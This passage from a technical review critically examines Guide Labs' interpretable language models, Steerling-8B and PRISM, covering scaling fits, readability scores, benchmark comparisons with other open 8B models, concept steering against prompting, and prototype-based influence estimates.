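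The loss floors don't settle the matter either, because the intervals overlap in both pairs. The estimates imply that ordinary diffusion models can never get below 2.66, while those with the module could approach 1.94, but the interval for the second figure runs from 0.14 to 2.47. The experiments stop too far from any floor to locate it. The intervals for the two next-token floors did not overlap in the June version of the report, but they do in the August revision, which widened the interval for the concept family without changing the estimate.

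It is also hard to check whether the performance penalty is small, because the team's scaling results include curves for the four families but no figure for the gap, either in nats or as a compute multiplier. With a loss exponent of −0.060, a model whose loss is 5% too high needs 1.05^(1/0.060), or about 2.3 times, as much compute to close the gap. A model whose loss is 1% too high needs about 1.2 times as much.

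The module's effect on the best model size is even less clear. For next-token models, it raises the size exponent from 0.528 to 0.621, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 4.2 times as large, instead of 3.4 times. For diffusion models, the module lowers the exponent to 0.503 after annealing according to the report's tables, but raises it to 0.686 according to the report's text.

Nobody can calculate a diffusion model's exact loss, so the team estimated an upper bound by masking a random share of the tokens and averaging the error over different shares. It compared four ways of doing this on the ordinary diffusion models. The losses differed by up to one nat, and the loss exponents ranged from −0.071 to −0.039, a wider spread than the difference the module makes. The estimates differ because compute helps much more when most of the text is visible: the exponent was −0.120 with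 10% of tokens masked and −0.013 with 90% masked. The main comparison uses the same estimate for both diffusion families, so it is fair in that respect, but the team didn't test whether the module's effect depends on the estimate.

Ismail and colleagues had already described interpretability as a "fixed tax" in December 2025, based on three model sizes per family. Those models had no residual channel, yet their accuracy on five benchmarks almost matched that of ordinary models. In the later test that led the team to keep the residual, a 1.5-billion-parameter model without it had a worse validation loss throughout. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 with the residual and 0.25 for guessing. The designs differ in other ways, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but the nearly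 parallel curves for small models had given little indication that a model without the residual would fall behind like this.

With the residual in place, there is less reason to expect a large penalty, because the output step can recover the original hidden state and two of the three added losses adjust only the part of the module that detects unknown concepts. The concept loss, the substituted labels and the random removal of parts of the residual still affect the transformer. The sweep shows no sign that the resulting penalty grows between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, but this doesn't establish that it stays constant at 250 or more times that compute.

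### Forecasting the loss at 8 billion parameters

The team also used the small diffusion models with concepts to forecast Steerling-8B's loss. The joint fit predicted 2.61 nats, 0.11 below the actual loss of 2.72. The power law predicted about 2.25, which was 0.47 too low. It has no floor, so its predicted loss falls by the same percentage with each tenfold increase in compute.

The power law's failure also weakens the table's comparison of loss exponents, because those exponents come from power-law fits too. They describe the slopes within the range of the sweep, and at least one of those slopes did not hold beyond it.

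The joint forecast is much better, but its error of 0.11 nats is still large in terms of compute. By a rough calculation from the published fits, the joint curve reaches 2.72 with about a third of the compute that Steerling-8B used. Differences in training may explain some of this gap. The team trained Steerling-8B on a broader mixture of text, including mathematics and code, and for most of the training used a masking schedule that it later judged too aggressive.

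An accurate forecast would show that diffusion models with concepts follow a predictable curve, but they could do so even if the module greatly reduced performance. The direct test would be to compare Steerling-8B with an ordinary diffusion model that also has 8 billion parameters and was trained on the same text. Madsen and colleagues report no such model. They compare Steerling-8B with other groups' models, which differ from it in data, compute and usually training method.

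### Four measures of readability

Madsen and colleagues track four scores to find out whether models stay readable as they grow. Three of them measure properties that the training losses already encourage.

**Concept loss** measures how well the model predicts which known concepts the annotator assigned to a chunk of held-out text. It is the training loss for known concepts, averaged over the whole library, and lower is better. The plotted scores in the sweep all lie between about 0.002 and 0.003. They are this small because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given chunk. If ten concepts applied, a model that gave every concept a probability of 10 in 33,732, regardless of the text, would score about 0.0027. Without a baseline of this kind, a low concept loss is weak evidence that a model recognises concepts well.

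**Independence loss** is the squared covariance between the known and unknown parts of the hidden state, and lower is again better. It too is a training loss. The score depends on the length of the vectors and the width of the hidden state, as well as on how much information the two parts share. Halving the length of every known vector would cut the score to a quarter without changing any correlation. Because the formula averages over all pairs of coordinates, doubling the width would halve the score if each known coordinate had a correlation of 0.5 with the matching unknown coordinate and none with the others, even though the overlap in each coordinate stayed the same.

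**Concept contribution** is the share of a logit that comes from the concept module. If K, U and R are the contributions of the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual, it equals

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|)

averaged over predictions. The reconstruction loss and the random zeroing of the residual both push this share up. Because the formula ignores signs, large contributions that cancel each other also raise the share. With K = 20, U = −15 and R = 4, the logit is 9 and the concept contribution is 90%, yet the concepts supply a net 5 of the 9 points. The share also depends on how much capacity the unnamed concepts have. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, storing the unknown vectors in full instead of compressing them raised it from about 0.80 to 0.90.

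**Known concept alignment** tests whether concept vectors match their labels. For each concept in a random sample, the team lists the tokens whose logits its vector raises most. A language model, again the Mistral model that wrote the labels, then rates from 1 to 5 how well these tokens match the concept's name and description. For "hot drinks", a list with "tea", "kettle" and "espresso" should get a 5.

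Madsen and colleagues' statement that no training objective directly supervises alignment holds for the sweep, but training still encourages alignment indirectly. When true labels replace the predicted activations, the ordinary prediction loss ties each concept vector to the words that tend to appear under its label. In another 1.5-billion-parameter experiment, alignment reached about 3.7 when the team kept making this substitution half the time, and stalled near 2.6 when they phased it out. Steerling-8B's mid-training also included a loss that rewards a concept's characteristic words whenever the concept's vector is added to the hidden state, so the model's alignment score is not entirely independent of its training objectives.

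### How readability changed with scale

All four scores improved with compute in both concept families. To describe the trend, the team fitted each one with

m(C) = e ± A · C^(−β)

where e is the value that the score approaches as compute grows. These fits accounted for 49% to 75% of the variation between models. Much of the rest came from differences between models with the same budget, which this formula can't distinguish. The team therefore also fitted a version with separate terms for parameters and tokens, like the joint formula for loss. It accounted for 62% to 94%.

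Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with the number of parameters, and alignment improved mainly with the number of tokens. Concept contribution depended on both. At a fixed budget, training a smaller model on more text should therefore improve alignment, while training a larger model on less text should reduce the overlap between known and unknown concepts. Guide Labs suggests that a larger hidden state has more room to keep concepts apart, and that more text makes the meaning of each concept clearer. The first explanation is reasonable, but the averaging over pairs of coordinates could also account for part of the improvement in independence loss.

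For each fit to the small diffusion models, the next table shows the share of variation it explained in its own data (R²) and its prediction for Steerling-8B.

| Score | R², compute only | R², parameters and tokens | Forecast, compute only | Forecast, parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
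| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.93 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than predicted. The actual value of 1.55 was lower than the compute-only forecast of 2.16, but two and a half times the 0.62 predicted by the more detailed fit. The detailed fit matched the small models better on all four scores, yet its forecasts for independence loss and alignment were worse. It has five adjustable parameters instead of three, so it may have partly fitted chance variation in the small models' results. Steerling-8B's training also differed from theirs, since mid-training added a second penalty on overlap.

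The forecast for concept loss looks perfect only because the figures are rounded. Madsen and colleagues put the compute-only error at up to 0.0004, a large part of the range of scores in the sweep. The contribution forecasts were close, with errors of 0.04 and 0.03, although Steerling-8B's share of 0.876 was slightly above the detailed fit's estimated ceiling of 0.864.

Alignment is the score closest to what a reader of the model needs, but how far it will rise with more compute is uncertain. It levels off at 3.92 in the compute-only fit and rises to 5 in the detailed one. The compute-only curve puts alignment at about 3.6 at the sweep's largest budget. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute and scored less than 0.2 points higher.

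The evidence that larger models detect concepts better is also mixed. In the diffusion models, compute explained only about 1% of the variation in concept loss before annealing. In the earlier models of Ismail and colleagues, detection measured by AUROC did not improve with size. Unlike AUROC, concept loss also depends on whether the predicted probabilities are too high or too low. The later improvement in concept loss could therefore come from better-adjusted probabilities, even if larger models are no better at telling which passages contain a concept.

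## Steerling-8B on knowledge, generation and steering tests

Loss forecasts don't measure a model's abilities. Guide Labs pretrained Steerling-8B on 320 A100 processors for about 21 days, and the run reached its planned 1.2 trillion tokens without diverging. But the model scored little better than guessing on a standard knowledge test, and it responded unreliably when researchers amplified its concepts to steer it. Much of the finished model's ability came from repairs made after pretraining.

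### What the small trials missed

Madsen and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 50 billion tokens and ran five benchmarks on it. Three scores rose and roughly held. The other two, MMLU and WinoGrande, peaked about halfway through training and then fell. MMLU is a set of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to chemistry. In WinoGrande, the model must identify which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak to 29.8%, where guessing gives 25%. The team expected some of the bad signs to disappear as the training schedules settled, and let the run finish.

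The team later attributed the decline in both scores to the masking schedule. The typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80% during this run, and the scores began to fall at about the time it passed 50%. With most of the text hidden, the model has little context for predicting a missing word.

In trials with 1.5-billion-parameter models, this rising schedule had looked slightly better than a uniform one, which draws the share evenly from nearly the whole range. The small models were trained with the same increase, but on at most 30 billion tokens, and MMLU accuracy is close to chance at that size. They probably had too little knowledge for a loss to be noticeable.

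A later experiment directly tested whether heavy masking had caused the drops in scores. The team trained two copies of the pretrained model on another 10 billion tokens each. MMLU recovered to 41.6% in the copy trained with uniform masking but fell to 28.0% in the copy with masking held around 80%. WinoGrande rose to 62.8% in both, so heavy masking explains the lost knowledge well but the drop in WinoGrande poorly.

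The concept module had a separate problem. Independence loss, which measures overlap between known and unknown concepts, stayed low for two thirds of the run and then rose sharply to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues point to the heavy masking and to the declining use of substituted labels, which made the output step rely more on the model's own concept predictions. The only evidence is a rough match in timing. The substitution rate for known concepts had reached its minimum by the halfway point, well before the rise, although the rate for unknown concepts kept falling to the end. Over the whole run, the concept module's share of the logits rose from 0.62 to 0.85, which on its own would have made the model seem steadily easier to interpret.

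Mathematics and code were scarce, making up little more than 100 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens. None of the five benchmarks the team was watching tested programming or multi-step arithmetic, so the team noticed the weakness only at the end.

### The repairs

The team used mid-training on another 150 billion tokens to try to fix all these problems at once. It switched to uniform masking, lowered the learning rate to zero and changed the data. To choose the data mixture, it trained four copies of the model on 10 billion tokens each. A mixture heavy in mathematics raised scores on school word problems from 14.0% to 44.1% but made the model slightly worse on one of two programming tests. Training only on code barely changed the MMLU score, which reached 30.3%. The team picked a mixture that improved scores on all seven benchmarks, and the final version was about a fifth code and a tenth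 mathematics.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Pretrained (%) | Mid-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 29.8 | 46.4 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 14.0 | 44.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 48.4 | 52.3 |
| HellaSwag | Sensible endings | 67.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | Who or what a sentence refers to | 59.6 | 64.2 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 4.9 | 8.5 |
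| MBPP | Short programs | 0.4 | 11.0 |

Mathematics improved greatly, but programming remained very weak. Known and unknown concepts became only modestly better separated. The independence loss fell from 1.91 to 1.55 with the second independence penalty in place, whereas the corresponding final stage cut it by a factor of three to ten in the small diffusion models of the scaling sweep.

### Against six older models

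Madsen and colleagues compare the mid-trained model with six open base models of similar size, which have not yet been tuned to follow instructions. The seven benchmarks are the first five in the table above, plus PIQA, which tests everyday physical sense, and MATH, a set of competition problems. The next table gives the averages, along with Madsen and colleagues' estimates of each peer's training compute as a multiple of Steerling-8B's. The third column leaves out GSM8K and MATH. The last column covers tuned versions on a different set of tests.

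| Model | Training compute | Base, all seven (%) | Base, without mathematics (%) | Tuned, six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 | not compared |
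| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 | 55.4 |

Steerling-8B's average is 6.2 points, or about 11%, below the peer average of 57.8. Madsen and colleagues call it competitive, and ahead of models with comparable compute. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek on the full set, but only because of mathematics, which mid-training specifically targeted. It scores 44.4% on GSM8K, compared with 13.1% for Llama 2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. Without the two mathematics tests, it has the lowest average of the seven models. LLaDA, which also used about twice Steerling-8B's compute, is ten points ahead.

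The comparison also leaves out programming, where Steerling-8B is weakest. Steerling-8B scored 8.5% on HumanEval and 11.0% on MBPP, while LLaDA scored 35.4% and 40.0%, according to *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026). The comparison may also understate Steerling-8B's relative performance, because the peers' scores come from several groups' own reports and the test formats may differ. OLMo 2 scored 79.8% on ARC-Challenge while every other model in the table scored between 45% and 54%, which looks like the result of a different format.

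### Answering in its own words

Guide Labs then tuned the model on a public collection of instructions and answers, which the Atlas annotator had labelled with concepts. This introduced a fault in which the model filled a 64-token block with end-of-text markers, one at a time from the last position to the first, leaving no room for text. In the training data, these markers often appear next to one another at the end of a block, so once the model had placed one, it could easily predict another beside it. The team fixed this by forbidding the marker during generation. A separate marker still shows where an answer ends.

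The tuned model averages 33.6% on six tests, compared with 45.4% for its five peers. The gap of almost 12 points is roughly double the gap before tuning. The choice of tests could explain part of the increase, since the tuned comparison drops HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande and adds two hard sets of exam and science questions. But on the four tests that appear in both comparisons (MMLU, ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and MATH), the same five peers led Steerling-8B by 5 points before tuning and by almost 15 after it. The peers gained nearly 11 points on average, while Steerling-8B gained about 1.

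The testing method also changed between the base and tuned models. Researchers often test a base model by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, but Guide Labs and LLaDA's developers had their tuned models write the answers out. LLaDA's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 45.9% to 88.5%, probably because the tuned model could see the options side by side and name one, while Steerling-8B's fell from 52.3% to 50.5%.

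Tuning also moved the interpretability scores, not all in the same direction.

| Score | Pretrained | Mid-trained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

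Independence loss rose by 85%, to well above its value before the repairs. The text of the technical report calls this a decrease, but the figures show a rise, and the team interprets it as more overlap. The independence penalties still applied during tuning, so the team can only guess why the loss rose. One suggestion is that concepts change more abruptly between a question and its answer than between neighbouring passages of ordinary text. Longer concept vectors would also raise the loss, and would fit with the higher concept contribution. The gain in alignment is too small to mean much without an error margin.

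### What explains the gap?

Neither gap is simply the price of the concept module, because the models differ in so much else.

LLaDA is the closest match, since it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was trained on 2.3 trillion tokens. The two base models are level on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on PIQA and ARC-Challenge. LLaDA's lead comes mostly from MMLU (20 points), GSM8K (26) and MATH (23). Steerling-8B's masking schedule and the shortage of mathematics in its training data had hurt it in these areas, and 150 billion tokens of mid-training only partly repaired the damage. If the concept module were the main cause, it is not obvious why HellaSwag would be unaffected. This evidence is circumstantial, but it makes the data and the masking mistake more likely causes than the module.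 LLaDA also used twice the compute, which must account for some of its lead.

Diffusion itself seems less important. LLaDA's developers trained ordinary next-token models on the same data, with training budgets of up to 10²³ operations, and found that the two kinds did about equally well across six tasks. But LLaDA lets every position attend to every other, so this result doesn't rule out a performance loss from Steerling-8B's causal diffusion, which trailed an ordinary model in Guide Labs' own trials.

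Tuning could explain why the gap widened. iLLaDA, a successor to LLaDA, has no concept module, but it also compared less well with an ordinary model after tuning. As a base model it averages 63.9% on eight tests, slightly above the 63.3% of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. After tuning it averages 67.1% on seven tests, ten points below Qwen2.5. Nie and colleagues attribute this largely to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Qwen2.5 had received it, but iLLaDA had not, and neither had Steerling-8B. However, the original LLaDA also had only supervised tuning and still scored 21 points higher than Steerling-8B, so the lack of reinforcement learning can't fully explain the gap.

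Without a matched ordinary model, nobody can say whether the concept module lowered Steerling-8B's scores by five points or not at all.

### Where open 8B models stand now

Guide Labs made these comparisons in 2026 against older models. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and LLaDA, the most recent, from February 2025. Llama 3 8B led its size class in almost every category when Meta published *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but open models of this size have improved a great deal since.

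*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the tuned Steerling-8B scores 45% on MMLU and 51% on ARC-Challenge, compared with about 82% and 93% for Qwen3-8B and 78% and 92% for SDAR-8B-Chat, an open diffusion model. The base version of iLLaDA, released in June 2026, was trained on 12 trillion tokens, roughly nine times as much text as Steerling-8B. It scores 74.8% on MMLU, 81.9% on GSM8K and 50.0% on HumanEval. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) presents a much larger diffusion model, with 100 billion parameters, that averages 73.2% on a broad set of tests, close to the 73.6% of Qwen3-30B.

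Steerling-8B, a model with named concepts, performs roughly as well as open models from 2023. No model of this kind yet comes close to current open models of the same size.

### Steering against prompting

A user might accept weaker answers in return for better control. To test control, Madsen and colleagues picked 72 concepts at random and had the model continue a fixed prompt while they added the target concept's vector to the hidden state in the later layers. The remaining layers can adapt to the added vector, which may keep the text coherent. However, unlike with an edit to an activation in the concept module, the effect on the logits can't be calculated exactly in advance.

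In the prompting condition, the concept's name and description went in front of the prompt instead. A Mistral model scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on how well it read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages. Unlike AxBench, this test had no rating for following instructions.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
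|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short trial without steering training, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short trial with steering training, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the pretrained model, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strong the steering was. The team attributes this to pretraining, which did not include added concept vectors, so the layers had not learned to use them. As in AxBench, good detection did not guarantee good steering. Guide Labs reports an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in the base model it released in February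 2026.

To fix this, the team added four short training phases early in mid-training. These used about 400 million tokens of text, with concept labels on individual tokens instead of whole chunks. The team added a concept's vector at the labelled positions and trained the model to activate that concept in the module and to favour its characteristic words.

The two short trials in the table show the effect of the steering phases. Both continued from the pretrained model for 10 billion tokens of the mathematics-heavy mixture, but only one included the steering phases. The harmonic mean rose from 1.020 to 1.088 without them and to 1.189 with them. Benchmark scores hardly changed. Most of the gain from the steering phases was in quality, which suggests that the model did not simply learn to raise the judge's scores by adding the characteristic words that the training rewards.

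Madsen and colleagues did not retest prompting on the mid-trained model. Prompting scored 1.156 on the damaged pretrained model, which is still slightly higher than the 1.148 that steering reached after the repairs. Mid-training may have made prompting more effective as well. The results therefore give no reason to think that steering Steerling-8B works better than prompting it.

The harmonic mean of the averages can also overstate steering performance, because the concept can appear in one continuation and the fluent prose in another. Scoring each continuation separately and then averaging, as AxBench does, gives 0.843 for steering before mid-training and 0.963 after.

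An earlier company test produced a different balance between concept and quality scores. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and reported a concept score of 0.783 and a quality score of 1.371, for a harmonic mean of 0.997. That test had no prompting baseline. When Guide Labs later announced a chat service built on the tuned model, Plant and Guo (2026) acknowledged in *Introducing Clarity* that users can often get the effect of amplifying a concept by changing the prompt.

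### Switching concepts off

Plant and Guo argue that suppression is the better use, because a prompt is a less reliable way to keep something out of an answer. In their example, the model describes a computer scientist as a man, and switching off a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" makes the description gender-neutral. The demonstration is neat but slightly worrying, because the concept's label does not mention gender. One example can't show whether the edit just removed words such as "man" or the concept had come to carry gender information, which would be leakage.

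Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tests a related method, concept control, on prompts that ask for harmful material. The base model produced harmful answers 80% of the time. Concept control cut this to 29%, a bigger improvement than fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples achieved. Of its two techniques, one switched off concepts active in the harmful answer, and the other copied the entire pattern of concept activations from the sentence "I cannot help with that". Copying a pattern doesn't require understanding the concepts in it, so success with the second technique is weak evidence that the labels are right. A model that refused every request would have scored 0%, and the company gives no refusal rate for harmless prompts.

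The only outside test had less favourable results. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave the base model 400 short medical cases and checked whether it recognised the 144 that needed urgent attention. It missed 93. On the physician-written cases, the researchers then tried to correct its mistakes by steering the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Steering random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, which was not significantly different.

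Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contribute very little to the model's output, and note that 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01. But the design should produce a percentage that high, because the module uses only 32 of the library's 33,732 concepts at a time. The remaining 0.08% amounts to about 27 concepts.

A simpler explanation is that the model could not do the task. It flagged 35% of the dangerous cases and 30% of the harmless ones as dangerous, so its answers were close to random. An intervention that only made the model answer again at the same rate would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and spoil about 30 of the 47 hits, which is very near the result for random concepts. The best setting for the hazard concepts switched them off, which is the opposite of what should help a model notice danger. The experiment is good evidence that concept steering can't make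 Steerling-8B succeed at a task beyond its ability. Whether steering can correct occasional mistakes on a task the model mostly gets right is still untested.

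## PRISM: predictions built from training-data prototypes

In PRISM, another Guide Labs design, training ties each readable vector to similar passages in the training text. A person can learn what a vector stands for by reading those passages, without a concept library like Steerling-8B's. The approach comes from image classifiers that explain how they labeled an image by showing the training images it resembles.

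### How a prediction is built

Ley and colleagues place PRISM's learned vectors, the prototypes, just before the output step of an otherwise ordinary transformer. Their largest models have 16,384. The model computes the cosine similarity between the final hidden state z and every prototype, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the k highest, for instance 32. These similarities become the weights aᵢ in a sum of prototypes pᵢ. As in Steerling-8B, the logits split exactly into the contributions of the readable vectors and that of a residual r:

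logits = Σᵢ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr

W is the matrix of stored token vectors, so Wpᵢ lists the effect of prototype i on every token in the vocabulary. The list is fixed, and context determines only its weight, as with the sense vectors of a Backpack, except that here all words share one set of prototypes. Earlier prototype classifiers learned a separate weight from each prototype to each class. Ley and Adebayo (2025), who first described the design in *PRISM*, calculate that doing the same here would add 100 million weights for 2,000 prototypes and 50,000 tokens.

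Because the weights cannot be negative, only prototypes that the context resembles contribute to a prediction. These prototypes can still lower a token's score, since Wpᵢ has negative entries.

### Tying prototypes to text

Nothing in this equation makes a prototype resemble any real passage. Two clustering losses do that, by pushing up the following scores:

R₁ = the average, over prototypes, of the similarity to the nearest hidden state

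R₂ = the average, over token positions, of the similarity to the nearest prototype

Raising R₁ keeps every prototype close to something in the training text, and raising R₂ keeps every position close to some prototype. Another loss penalises the length of the residual. After training, a program scans the text and saves the positions most similar to each prototype. A language model then writes a label for each prototype from the passages at those positions and the tokens the prototype makes more likely.

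Ley and colleagues tested the clustering losses on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with models of 124 million parameters. The losses raised R₁ from 0.179 to 0.987, equivalent to reducing the angle from about 80 degrees to 9, while validation loss rose by only 0.008 nats. In a sentence about a birthday cake, the most important prototype favoured "tiger", "gorilla" and "child" without clustering, and "cake", "pastry" and "batter" with it.

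Passages that are close together in the model's hidden states need not look alike to a reader. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, people rated how similar pictures were to the prototypes of a model called ProtoTree. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. The evidence that PRISM's prototypes make sense consists of selected examples and automatic labels, not human ratings.

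### What Timmy needed a little of

One worked example uses a sentence in which Timmy learns that a broken thing "can be fixed with a little", with the next word missing. The model considers "help", "bit", "glue", "love" and "patience" plausible. Sixteen prototypes are active, and Ley and colleagues examine four:

| Prototype | Apparent role | Tokens it supports here |
|---|---|---|
| P605 | Common phrases | bit |
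| P76 | Practical action | help, work, fix |
| P884 | Care and effort | love, care, kindness, effort, creativity |
| P497 | Social support | help, love, patience |

This breakdown shows why the model might prefer one word to another. "Bit" gets most of its support from the phrase prototype, and "help" from practical action and social support. The passages nearest to P884 involve care, effort and creativity, which fits the tokens it favours. But the published chart combines the other 12 prototypes and, according to its caption, the residual in a single column, so readers can't tell how much the residual contributed.

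A prototype from a larger model illustrates the limits of such explanations. It completes place names and is active after "The Riverwalk in San". Its top tokens are "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio", apparently in that order. The Riverwalk is in San Antonio, but the prototype's effect on the vocabulary is fixed, so it would still favour "Francisco". If the model correctly predicts "Antonio", other prototypes or the residual must supply the fact. Many prototypes are similarly general. Ley and Adebayo estimate that a little over half deal with word forms and grammar, about 7% with medicine and biology, and 5% with science and technology.

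### How much the residual does

To measure the residual's importance, Ley and colleagues removed it from the TinyStories models and recorded how much the loss rose. They also calculated the average rank of the correct token in the active prototypes' lists, giving more weight to prototypes that contributed more. A low rank means the prototypes point specifically to the correct token.

| Active prototypes per token | Validation loss | Rise in loss without the residual | Average rank of the correct token |
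|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.253 | 0.951 | 5.3 |
| 16 | 1.251 | 0.636 | 15.4 |
| 32 | 1.250 | 0.364 | 44.3 |
| 64 | 1.246 | 0.196 | 43.1 |

Removing the prototypes instead raises the loss by about 8 nats, so Ley and colleagues conclude that the prototypes contribute most to the model's predictions. That is fair, but removing the residual still nearly doubles the perplexity with 16 active prototypes. The table also shows a trade-off that validation loss does not capture. Using more active prototypes leaves less to the residual, but it makes the explanation vaguer and longer to read.

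A single percentage for the prototypes' share would be misleading. For the same 16-prototype model, the published tables list the residual's share as 14.7% and the prototypes' share of the positive support for the correct token as 94.1%. These add up to more than 100%, so they must be based on different definitions.

The scaling results for larger models include the reconstruction error, which stays between about 0.06 and 0.09, but not the loss without the residual. A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small effect on predictions. When the team replaced the final hidden states of a TinyStories PRISM with an SAE's reconstruction of them, the loss rose by 0.262 nats, even though the relative squared error was only 0.038.

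### From 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters

Each PRISM model in the main sweep is compared with an ordinary model of the same size that has the same layers, optimiser and training text. Steerling-8B has no such comparison. The table shows results after training on 10 billion tokens of either FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages, or a mixture based on Nemotron-CC that also includes code and scientific text. Losses are calculated from the published perplexities, and accuracy is the average over seven multiple-choice benchmarks.

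| Text | Parameters | Loss, ordinary | Loss, PRISM | Gap | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 124M | 3.07 | 3.16 | 0.09 | 44.2 | 42.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 355M | 2.88 | 3.01 | 0.13 | 46.2 | 44.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 774M | 2.78 | 2.91 | 0.13 | 47.4 | 45.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.6B | 2.72 | 2.77 | 0.05 | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| Nemotron mixture | 1.6B | 2.74 | 2.88 | 0.14 | 49.7 | 47.3 |

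The good result at 1.6 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu comes from a later run with different settings, so it does not show that the gap closes with size. That run used 16,384 prototypes with 32 active, instead of 8,192 with 256 active, and halved the weights of the clustering losses. The first run at this size, which Ley and Adebayo reported in December 2025, had a gap of 0.11. On the Nemotron mixture, the gap at the same size is the largest in the table.

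In the original runs, the loss gap stayed between 0.11 and 0.13 for the three larger sizes, but the compute multiplier probably grew with model size. By a rough interpolation between the ordinary models, the 355-million-parameter PRISM performs like an ordinary model half its size, the 774-million one like a model 2.6 times smaller, and the first 1.6-billion one like a model about three times smaller. Since all the models trained on the same number of tokens, these ratios approximate compute multipliers. With the later settings, the ratio for the 1.6-billion model falls to about 1.7. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because 10 billion tokens is too little text for the larger models, so extra parameters help them less.

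On the Nemotron mixture, PRISM needed more than 40 billion tokens to reach the loss that the ordinary model reached with 10 billion. That implies a multiplier of about four, though this estimate may be too high if the intermediate results come from one long run whose learning rate had not yet fallen. After 50 billion tokens, five times as many as the ordinary model used, PRISM was slightly ahead in both loss and accuracy.

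At 1.6 billion parameters, the prototype layer adds 1.7% to the model's size and slows training by under 3%, so almost all of the penalty comes from how the extra losses affect learning. R₁ stayed at 0.94 or higher and R₂ above 0.86 in every run, so the prototypes remained close to training text as the models grew.

### Which training text mattered?

Like the results of Steerling's similarity search, a prototype's nearest passages show resemblance, not influence on a prediction.

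Influence functions address the causal question. They estimate how the loss on a prediction would change if the developers had trained the model without a particular example:

influence = g(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Here g is the gradient, which lists how much the loss on a text would change with a small change in each parameter. If two texts have similar gradients, training on one also helps with the other. The Hessian matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss and corrects for interactions between parameters. For a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC.

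Ley and colleagues make the problem smaller by considering only changes to the prototypes and holding everything else fixed. A training position then has zero gradient for every prototype that is inactive there. For each position, the system can store a short record of the active prototypes, their weights, the next token and a summary of the model's prediction. It can later score that position against a query without running the model on it again.

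The clustering losses also give H a simpler structure. Ley and colleagues prove that, with the active prototypes held fixed, H splits into a part that depends on which prototypes are active together and a separate block for each prototype. Stronger clustering makes the separate blocks more important, so an approximation that takes less compute by ignoring interactions between prototypes should lose less accuracy.

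The team tested this on a 124-million-parameter TinyStories model with five query contexts. The stored version kept about 80% of the training sequences that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%. It was 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC on the same 20-gigabyte processor. Without the stored records, PRISM was only twice as fast as EK-FAC, so nearly all of the speed-up comes from preparing the training text in advance. When the team compressed EK-FAC's gradients to take up the same storage, the gradients preserved less of the original ranking than PRISM's records did.

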